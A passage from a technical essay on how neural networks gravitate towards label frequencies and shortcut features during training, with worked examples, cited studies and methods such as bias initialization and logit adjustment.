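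When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues compared this reliance with that of the best possible classifier, which also makes some use of a correlated shortcut. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear networks had little.

That last result seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding of shortcut learning in linear networks, but the two studies use different baselines. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the best classifier, whereas in Lim and colleagues' model the best linear fit already favours the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues' theory also assumes very little variance within each class, which removes most of the imbalance in the formula above.

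Their theory predicts that ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features. We can't infer much about the size of the bias from it, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. The experiments on images are more informative. A ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. On Waterbirds, the network did better on mismatched pictures when the researchers enlarged the birds, blanked out parts of the background or removed its colour. These changes left the share of mismatched pictures the same, so frequency can't explain the improvement.

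Availability and frequency have similar effects on the gradient. Larger input values make each update bigger, and a more common feature gets more updates. How quickly a feature is learned depends on the total of its updates, so an uncommon feature can still be learned quickly if its input values are large.

The group that benefits can also change during training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved the equations for a linear classifier that learns from two groups with slightly different correct rules. When the groups differ in their label shares, the classifier first favours the group that is larger and less varied, because guessing that group's common label works well. It then favours the group with the larger variance, whose inputs produce bigger updates. At the end of training with a small learning rate, it favours the group for which

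$$\text{share of the data} \times \sqrt{\text{variance}}$$

is larger. In one of their examples, a group with 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1 scores 0.24, and a group with 25% and a variance of 0.5 scores 0.18. The larger group is ahead at first, falls behind, and finishes ahead.

Experiments with small nonlinear networks show similar reversals. On CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues used brightness in place of variance. A group with 20% of the pictures had the lower loss at first because its pictures were brighter, but later the larger group's loss was lower. Changing the groups' shares made almost no difference for most of training. The groups contained both labels in equal numbers, so always giving the same label had no advantage. The result therefore doesn't seem to contradict the minority initial drop, in which a rare class gets worse from the start.

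### A shortcut based on token roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested a shortcut in transformers that they trained from scratch. Each prompt gives an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then the first two tokens of a new one. After "cat dog cat, sun moon", the right answer is "sun". After "cat dog dog, sun moon", it is "moon". (The real prompts used arbitrary tokens.)

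The intended solution is to compare the third token with the first two. Li and Webb created a shortcut by restricting some tokens to a single role during training. When every token has a fixed role, half appear only as A and half only as B. The third token is then enough to identify the pattern, because an A token in that position always means ABA. At test time, they swapped the roles, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer while the comparison still worked.

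With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, accuracy on prompts with reversed roles fell as the share of tokens with fixed roles rose. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near its ceiling throughout, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

Li and Webb also changed the networks' internal representation of the third token's role and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other pattern required. This rate dropped from 98% when no tokens had fixed roles to nearly 0% when all did, which suggests that the networks had stopped representing roles separately from tokens.

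With a large vocabulary, however, the networks did well on reversed roles even when every token had a fixed role in training. No training example contradicted the shortcut, so exceptions can't have led the networks to the general rule. They more likely learned it because the shortcut was slow to learn. A network has to learn each token's role separately, and with 10,000 tokens, any one of them appears in only about 0.04% of prompts, compared with 4% when there are 100. Every prompt, by contrast, gives practice in comparing tokens, so with a large vocabulary the general rule was the feature that helped with most examples.

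When no tokens had fixed roles, small vocabularies also produced a temporary stage of relying on token statistics. With 50 tokens, the standard network of 86 million parameters first reached 95% accuracy this way. Its flip rate was 0% at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with half a million parameters took longer to reach 95% accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small to solve the task with token statistics.

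The larger network changed its method when its accuracy was already high and its loss was low. That is hard to explain if learning requires a large remaining gradient. But the networks were trained with a version of Adam, so a small gradient may have been enough.

### Which shortcuts last?

Some shortcuts disappear almost completely. In another case that Jain and colleagues solved, a misleading direction in the data gives the right label for 90% of examples, while a second direction gives it for all of them. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the misleading direction, then turns away from it and ends almost perfectly aligned with the correct one. The time it takes to align is proportional to $1/(v+\Delta)$ for the misleading direction and $1/\Delta$ for the correct one, where $v$ is the strength of the misleading direction and $\Delta$ is the variance of the data. With their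 values of $v=16$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the correct direction takes 161 times as long.

Several conditions in this model favour recovery. A tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, and fresh examples at every step rule out memorization. Squared error keeps the gradient on each example proportional to its error. A single linear rule fits all the examples, so the solution with the lowest loss is close to that rule.

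A shortcut that the network has already learned tends to last when the remaining examples give too little gradient for learning the better feature. This happens when there are few or no exceptions to the shortcut, or when the network memorizes them. The size of the remaining gradient doesn't fully determine whether a shortcut lasts, though. In Lim and colleagues' model, the exceptions still produce errors, but following their gradient would raise the loss on all the other examples.

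Shortcuts differ most from the constant solution in that a shortcut can fit every training example, as brightness did for the cats and dogs, and then nothing in the training data shows that it is wrong. A constant answer is always wrong on some examples if the dataset contains more than one label. In the 90/10 data, a feature that identifies the label correctly still has 36% of its initial gradient when the network reaches the constant solution.

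## Does the most frequent answer keep its pull after training?

A trained classifier no longer gives every input the same answer, but its output can move back towards the constant solution when an input is unlike its training data. Trained language models also tend to favour common answers in some situations where a rare one is right. This could be a remnant of early training, a sensible use of base rates under uncertainty, or a result of too few training examples of the rare case.

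Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. Some changes were artificial, such as noise or blur, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs. They scored the size of each change by training a simple classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The score is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The networks' outputs came closer to the constant solution as the score increased.

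When the classes are balanced, the constant solution under cross-entropy is a uniform guess, so a network that had only lost confidence would also seem to approach it. Networks that predicted a number and a margin of uncertainty provide a better test, because their constant solution has a wide margin, while shrinking all the outputs would narrow the margin. The predicted margin widened as the inputs became stranger. The evidence from product reviews is weaker, because it includes only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify anyway.

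### Why an unfamiliar input leads back to a constant

Kang and colleagues found that as they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the weighted part of the signal (everything except the bias terms) shrank in the later layers. The unfamiliar inputs lined up less well with the patterns the weights respond to. The bias terms didn't shrink, so they made up more of the output. When the researchers set the weighted part of a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the constant solution.

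In the 90/10 example, suppose the biases favour A by the logarithm of 9 (about 2.2) and a clear picture of B contributes −6. The network then behaves as follows when distortion weakens the picture's contribution:

| Contribution that remains | Probability given to A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 0% | 90% |

A badly distorted picture of the minority class would therefore get the majority label.

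The biases needn't date from the early stage, although this looks like a return to it. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified deep network, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the label shares if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. Long training would produce this bias even if the network had never passed through the constant solution.

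There are exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to fool a network, its outputs moved further from the constant solution and the weighted parts grew. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the pictures moved the outputs towards the constant solution, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

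*Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts these results with networks whose outputs keep growing as the input moves away from the training data. It attributes the difference partly to softmax and normalization layers, which limit how large outputs and internal signals can get. Softmax alone can't explain the difference, because growing scores would push one probability towards 1 instead of moving all the probabilities towards the label shares. The paper also warns that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a wildly wrong number, because people are less likely to question it.

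More recent evidence from models for tabular data is indirect. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector for harmful changes in the data and attribute its success partly to the models' lower confidence on changed inputs. Lower confidence is consistent with the models going back to predicting each label according to how often it occurs, but doesn't establish that they do.

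### Using the constant solution for caution

Kang and colleagues used the effect to make a network abstain when it was likely to be wrong. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained the network to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As they added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

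The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%, and that threshold would be easy to add to a classifier. The researchers also tested a classifier with an ideal threshold, which they set using the changed data itself. The reward-predicting network came closer to this ideal than to the ordinary classifier, but the researchers don't present the network as the best available method.

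### What remains inside a language model

Language models also move towards a constant prediction when they are unsure. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the less confident a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was, the closer its predictions were to the overall word frequencies. Some of this is automatic, because a confident model gives nearly every word a probability close to zero, so its prediction is far from any broad distribution.

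They also found neurons in the last layer that adjust each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Adding $c\log f_i$ to the score of a token with frequency $f_i$ multiplies its probability by $f_i^c$ before softmax rescales the total to 1. With $c = 0.1$, if one token is 10,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.5.

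One of these neurons brought the predictions closer to the word frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model gives common tokens too much probability on average. That would fit the extra weight on frequent words that Michaelov and colleagues observed late in training, though the inference rests on a single neuron. When a model adjusts its reliance on word frequencies from one prediction to the next, that reliance is easier to explain as hedging than as a leftover from early training.

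Trained models also use the bigram subnetworks that Chang and Bergen isolated. The one they studied in most detail in Pythia 1B has only about 1.4 million weights. When they removed it, the model wrote incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, much like the output of a model after 100 training steps. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

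Chang and Bergen also searched for a small set of weights that best preserved the full model's own predictions. This set shared 15 times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as chance would predict, so later abilities seem to build on the bigram weights. Training continued to change those weights. With half a million weights, the correlation with bigram surprisals reached 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training.

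These findings don't show that the model makes a bigram prediction internally and then corrects it, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that they do. Bigram statistics are easy to extract from a trained model. In Pythia 1B, a single linear transformation of the token embeddings, without any of the model's layers, reached a correlation of 0.936.

### Improbable answers to simple tasks

Because language models learn by predicting text, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would be more accurate when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where only one answer is right and how common it is shouldn't matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

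*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated this kind of test on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. On a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Newer models have long since replaced both GPT-4 and o1, so these accuracies don't show how well current models perform.

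Bayes' rule shows how a model could make these errors while using base rates sensibly. For two candidate answers $a$ and $b$ to an encoded message $x$,

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The base rates $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ have no influence on a perfect decoder, because only the right answer could have produced the message. Suppose instead that a model's imperfect decoding favours the right answer by 1,000 to 1, but a wrong answer is 10,000 times as common in text. The wrong answer then comes out 10 times as likely as the right one. If the decoding improves to 1,000,000 to 1, the right answer comes out 100 times as likely as the wrong one, although the base rates haven't changed.

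The effect could therefore fade as models get better at the task. But training also includes fewer examples of improbable text, so too little data would cause the same errors.

### The most common label in a prompt

When language models are given a few labelled examples in the prompt and asked to label a new case, they tend to favour the most frequent label among the examples, the labels near the end, and labels that were common in the training text, according to earlier findings summarised in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025). *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) cites a strong correlation between how common a label's name was and how often GPT-3 chose it. *BiasICL* (2025) found that models which read images also chose a label more often when more of the examples had it.

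Only a preference for names that were common in the training text could be a remnant of early training. A model must read the prompt to favour the most common label in it, so that bias is itself a use of context. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) offers an explanation for this bias that doesn't involve early training, in which attention copies label information from examples that resemble the new case, and a label with more examples receives more attention in total.

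The bias can be extreme. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight examples labeled "cat" or "dog", followed by a description of a dog. When seven of the labels were "cat", Qwen3-8B preferred "dog" to "cat" 42% of the time. When all eight were "cat", it never did. In one test, a single "dog" example reversed this failure when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

Base rates alone can't easily explain a score of zero. After eight "cat" labels, a standard estimate that initially treats every proportion of cats as equally likely puts the odds at 9 to 1 against "dog". If the description fits a dog 100 times better than a cat, the odds should still favor "dog" by about 11 to 1. A model might instead infer that the task is always to answer "cat", which eight identical labels suggest.

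Liu argues against such a Bayesian account, partly because nonsense labels also blocked the right answer. When the examples were labelled with five different nonsense words, four models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. But a sensible reader might also conclude that the answers in this task are nonsense words. Liu's stronger evidence is from the layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time, even with eight misleading labels, but the later layers overrode it. The information was available in the model, so a lack of training data about dogs can't explain the error.

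A larger model shows a milder bias. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, gave Qwen3.5-27B 689 examples of reasoning steps, 77% of them correct, and asked it to judge 462 new ones. It accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 42 of the 104 wrong ones. A separate predictor using the same examples and Qwen's representations of them rejected 93 of the wrong steps, so the examples contained enough information to find most of the errors. But the comparison didn't vary the balance of the labels, so it can't show how many errors Qwen would have missed with balanced examples.

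The pull of a common label can be stronger for one label than for another. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers about videos were right, with four examples in the prompt. When three of the four were "yes", the model accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, while human judges accepted 56.5%. When three were "no", it accepted 58%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes", so the "no" examples had to overcome that lean. Only one set of examples had a "yes" majority, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

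### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell the possible causes apart, researchers would need to control which training examples a model gets and when. They could train two small language models on the same sentences about lamb, in a different order. At the start, "lamb" would mean the meat in 80% of one model's sentences and the animal in 80% of the other's. Each model would then train on the other's first set of sentences, and both would spend the rest of training on identical text in which 80% of the uses of "lamb" mean the meat.

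The test would include neutral sentences, such as "she saw the lamb", and clear ones, such as "she stroked the friendly lamb". In one further version, the later text would use the meanings equally often. In another, it would keep the 80/20 split but contain ten times as many different sentences.

| Explanation | Reverse the early order | Make the later split 50/50 | Use ten times as many sentences |
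|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant of early training | Preference changes | Some preference remains | Preference fades slowly, if at all |
| Sensible use of base rates | No change | Preference on neutral sentences disappears | Preference on neutral sentences remains |
| Too few rare examples | No change | Fewer errors on clear sentences about the animal | Fewer errors on clear sentences about the animal |

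More than one explanation could be true, in which case the experiment would measure how much each contributes. The researchers would also have to vary the length of the later training to distinguish a remnant from slow forgetting.

A simpler version would work for image classifiers. Researchers could train a network on 90/10 data, continue for a long time on 50/50 data, and then distort the test pictures until the network could no longer recognise them. If its outputs moved towards 90/10, the network would have kept a default from its earlier training, whereas a move towards 50/50 would mean that later training had replaced it.

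## Can the early stage be shortened, and does that help?

Programmers can skip most of the first stage by setting a network's output biases to match the label frequencies before training. This usually saves some steps, and in a few cases the network doesn't train without it, but it doesn't teach the network to use its input. The later delay before the network starts using context is harder to shorten.

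### How to recognise the early stage

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has reached the constant solution. Suppose 99% of the examples have label A and 1% have label B. One network in the table below separates out a group that contains every B example and 2% of the A examples. It gives B a probability of 34% in that group, which matches B's true share of the group.

| Network | Average loss | Accuracy | Recall on B |
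|---|---|---|---|
| Gives B 40% for every input | 0.515 | 99% | 0% |
| Gives B 1% for every input (the constant solution) | 0.056 | 99% | 0% |
| Gives B 34% in the suspicious group, 0% elsewhere | 0.019 | 99% | 0% |
| The same network, answering "B" whenever B gets over 30% | 0.019 | 98% | 100% |

Recall for each class shows that the first three networks never answer "B", but it doesn't distinguish the two that ignore their input from the one that has learned to detect every B. Lowering that network's threshold for answering "B" makes it far more useful but slightly less accurate.

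The loss is more informative. At the constant solution, it equals the entropy of the labels, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is 0.056 nats here. A loss that settles at this value suggests that the network is ignoring its input, but doesn't prove it. A network that uses its input would also have a loss of 0.056 if it were overconfident and gave B 94% in the suspicious group instead of 34%.

We can tell that a network is at the constant solution if its predicted probabilities hardly vary across inputs and their average matches the label shares. Low variation alone could also mean that an untrained network favours one class, and high variation could come from random starting weights.

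The early stage is better measured from the network's output probabilities than from its top answers. Gopalani and Hu counted how often a network gave the same answer twice in a row, but this count did not reveal the problem on a task where neighbouring answers always differ. The entropy of the outputs showed that the network was still reusing only a few tokens.

TensorFlow's tutorial *Classification on imbalanced data* trains a network to detect fraud using 284,807 real card transactions, of which only 492 are fraudulent. After one epoch, the network caught 12 of the 82 frauds in held-out data, and its accuracy was 99.84%, against 99.82% for the constant solution of never reporting fraud. But its loss was 0.0054 nats, well below the label entropy of 0.0132, and it ranked a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction 94% of the time, so it was already using the input. One epoch later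 it caught 54 of the 82.

When the constant solution's loss has no simple formula, it can be measured by experiment. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends training a second copy of the network with every input set to zero. If the network trained on real inputs does no better than this copy, it hasn't learned anything useful from its input.

To detect the later stage, one can compare the network's loss with that of the marginal prediction, such as 0.500 nats in the "lamb" example. This requires knowing how often each answer goes with each input, which nobody knows for natural text. A network could also reach the same average loss by solving some inputs and being confidently wrong on others. Measuring how much predictions vary across inputs doesn't reveal this stage, because marginal predictions also differ between inputs. Changing only the context, as in the shuffling test, is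 a more direct check.

### Starting at the label frequencies

With two classes, a network often has a single output score $b$ for the positive class and turns it into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-b})$. If 10% of the examples are positive and the other weights contribute almost nothing, the right starting bias is the log odds:

$$b = \ln\frac{0.1}{1-0.1} \approx -2.2$$

With more classes, each class's bias is the logarithm of its frequency.

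The slope for the bias is then zero from the first step, as at any constant solution, but the network has learned nothing that depends on the input. Setting the bias this way also doesn't prevent the early drop in recall on the rare class, because the network starts at the bottom of the drop. The fraud network started with its bias set this way and still missed 85% of frauds after an epoch.

The practice is older than its best-known source. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) traces it in language models back to 2007. Lin, Goyal and colleagues used it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) to train RetinaNet, a network that finds objects by classifying about 100,000 candidate boxes in each image, nearly all of them background. Training with ordinary cross-entropy diverged until they set the bias so that the network initially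 gave each box a 1% chance of containing an object. The network then reached an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 30.2.

They wanted stability and chose 1% for convenience, although it is much higher than the true frequency of objects. *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) puts that frequency near 0.001%, with about 80,000 background decisions for every one that involves an object. These detectors divide the total loss by the number of object boxes, so background errors add up quickly. By the paper's formula, the starting loss is about 55,000 when the initial predicted probability of an object is 50%, 809 when it is 1% and 12 when it is 0.001%.

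Even the lowest of these was too high in their experiments. Training with cross-entropy diverged until they also scaled the classification loss to match the loss for locating the boxes. Training from a 1% start diverged too, although it had worked for Lin and colleagues, so other settings matter besides the bias.

Karpathy generalized the advice in his 2019 guide. He added that a network predicting quantities that average 50 should start with an output bias of 50, the constant prediction that minimizes squared error.

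Meister and colleagues tested the idea on translation between English and German, Afrikaans or Rundi. Before training, they set each token's output bias to the logarithm of its frequency. They trained from five random starts on each of six datasets. On five of the six, the average translation score over the first 20,000 updates was higher than with standard biases. The final score was also equal or better on five of the six.

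The output biases hardly moved during training, even when they started at zero. Networks whose biases started at zero still learned the token frequencies, so they must have stored them in other weights. The biases probably moved so little because each score adds up hundreds of weighted signals. If those signals have a common part, a tiny change to all the weights moves the score much further than a tiny change to one bias. Output biases can therefore supply the constant solution from the start, even if a transformer would otherwise have learned it through other weights.

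### Changing the pull of frequent classes

Other methods change how strongly each class affects training. In the 90/10 example, reweighting multiplies the loss on every B example by nine, and oversampling shows each one nine times as often. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaves it out afterwards. The table shows how steeply the loss changes with the scores when the network's own scores are equal.

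| Method | Slope from each A | Slope from each B | Total from A / from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.05 |
| Reweighting | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Oversampling | 0.5 | 0.5, nine times as often | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 / 0.09 |

All three methods balance the two classes, so nothing pushes the output biases towards A. Reweighting does this with large, occasional steps, which can be noisy in small batches. Oversampling repeats the same few examples, which makes them easier to memorize. The third method, used by Francazi and colleagues, normalizes each class's gradient.

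*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) points out that logit adjustment gives rare classes a larger gradient. At the start of training, this gradient is exactly the one that a network gets from biases set to the label frequencies. A network with such biases keeps them, while logit adjustment removes the frequencies before the network gives its answers.

Programmers can also make the correction after ordinary training by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this method from Bayes' rule. In the 90/10 case, it multiplies the odds of B by nine. It doesn't change the gradients or add to what the network has learned. If the network is at the constant solution, its prediction changes from 90/10 to 50/50 for every input.

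The correction causes more errors on the common class, A. Suppose that 80% of inputs of a certain kind are A. The correction raises the odds of B from 1:4 to 9:4, so the network answers "B" for all of them and is wrong 80% of the time. The correction is still worthwhile if missing a B is much worse than mistaking an A for a B, or if the two classes will be equally common in use.

Using resampling and logit adjustment together corrects for the same imbalance twice, and lowers accuracy on common classes more than either method alone. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares the methods on 100 classes of image, the most common with 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Accuracy was 64.3% on the common classes and 18.2% on the rare ones with resampling, and 62.4% and 26.1% with logit adjustment. Using both raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31.4% but cut it to 48.7%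 on the common ones, and overall accuracy was the lowest of the three. In the 90/10 example, using both would multiply the odds of B by 81, because each method would multiply them by 9.

Strong reweighting also hurt RetinaNet. Giving objects three times the weight of background raised its average precision from 30.2 to 31.1, but giving them 999 times the weight lowered it to 25.1. Lin and colleagues raised average precision to 34.0 with focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. An example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence counts a hundredth as much, whatever its class.

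Chen, Liu and colleagues doubt that detectors need this weighting. With the right starting bias and their scaling rule, they got 37.0 with ordinary cross-entropy and 36.4 with focal loss. They also argue that background is as common when a detector is in use as it is in training, so rebalancing prepares the detector for the wrong frequencies.

Rebalancing cannot make up for missing examples. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes that correcting the scores after training works only if the network's probabilities are already accurate. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the theory assumes a class looks the same in training and in use, which a handful of examples can't guarantee. When Mustapha and colleagues oversampled their 30 datasets, losses on the common classes offset most of the gain on rare ones.

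### Shortening the wait for context

The clearest way to shorten the later plateau is to give the network the right attention pattern. Gopalani and Hu's boost to attention worked even when they applied it at step 25, 50 or 75, after the network's internal representations had begun to merge. The representations immediately separated again. Trained embeddings together with the query and key weights were enough to remove the plateau. Adding the other attention weights sped up training only slightly.

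This is circular as a training method, because the experimenters took the pattern from a solved task. Changing the data is more practical. In the experiments with invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by showing the model some people's biographies more often than others, which requires no knowledge of the solution.

The theory suggests other interventions, but these are predictions, not results. One is a curriculum that starts with a few targets per string and adds the rest later. Sahasrabudhe's networks spent much less time in the early stage when they had fewer combinations to learn. If the mechanism for reading the selector carried over to the added targets, a network could learn it on the small set first. However, a network can memorize a small set without learning the mechanism.

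Another way to shorten the early stage is to add an auxiliary loss, which trains the network on the extra task of outputting the context. In the two-weight model, this would give the first weight $a$ a gradient that doesn't depend on $c$, so $a$ could grow before $c$ did. Once $a$ reached 1, $c$ would learn as fast as a bias term, and the plateau would be gone. Training on a variety of tasks could have the same effect if an easy task needed the same attention pattern as a hard one. Both methods fail if the extra task teaches the network features that the main task can't use.

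Meister and colleagues suggest extending their method by starting a model with bigram or trigram statistics. This might save the time the model would spend learning them, but it is unlikely to shorten the plateau that follows, because a network that starts at the marginal prediction starts on that plateau, where the gradient for using context can already be zero.

### Does the finished network change?

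In the simplest tests, a better starting bias only saves training steps. *Initializing the Bias in Output Layers*, a blog post by cmpatino, describes training an image network to tell frogs, 10% of the pictures, from everything else. With pretrained weights, runs with and without a starting bias set from the class frequencies were identical by the fifth epoch. With random weights, the runs with that bias led at first but had fallen behind by the fifth epoch. The two were similar once training converged, though that comparison rests on only two runs.

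Shortening the early stage also saves only a small share of training in long runs. Meister and colleagues' models took about 50,000 updates to converge, so skipping even 1,000 of them would save 2%.

The early stage matters more when something prevents the network from leaving it. Pellegrino and colleagues trained a network with the loss that ignores examples whose correct answer gets a probability of 0.1 or less. After 20 epochs, the network still correctly labelled every example of the class it initially favoured and did poorly on the others, whereas cross-entropy had corrected the preference by then. The same loss would be worse on 90/10 data. The constant solution gives B a probability of exactly 0.1, so the network would never learn from the B examples.

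Meister and colleagues' translation results are the best evidence that changing a network's initialization can change the trained network. When they removed the biases from a trained model whose initial predictions had matched the token frequencies, the rest of the network no longer favoured common tokens. Meister and colleagues suggest that this initialization leaves more of the network free to process context, or that it changes what the network learns early on. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only translation.

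They also tested whether passing through the constant solution does lasting harm. For the first part of training, they minimized

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\omega(p) \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p$ is the distribution in the data, $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $\omega(p)$ is the unigram distribution and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. That term rewards the model for staying away from the token frequencies. If learning them first caused a lasting preference for common words, the models should have ended up better. They ended up the same or worse, including on text unlike their training data. But the penalty also pushes a model away from correct predictions, since common tokens really are common, so it could have hidden a small benefit.
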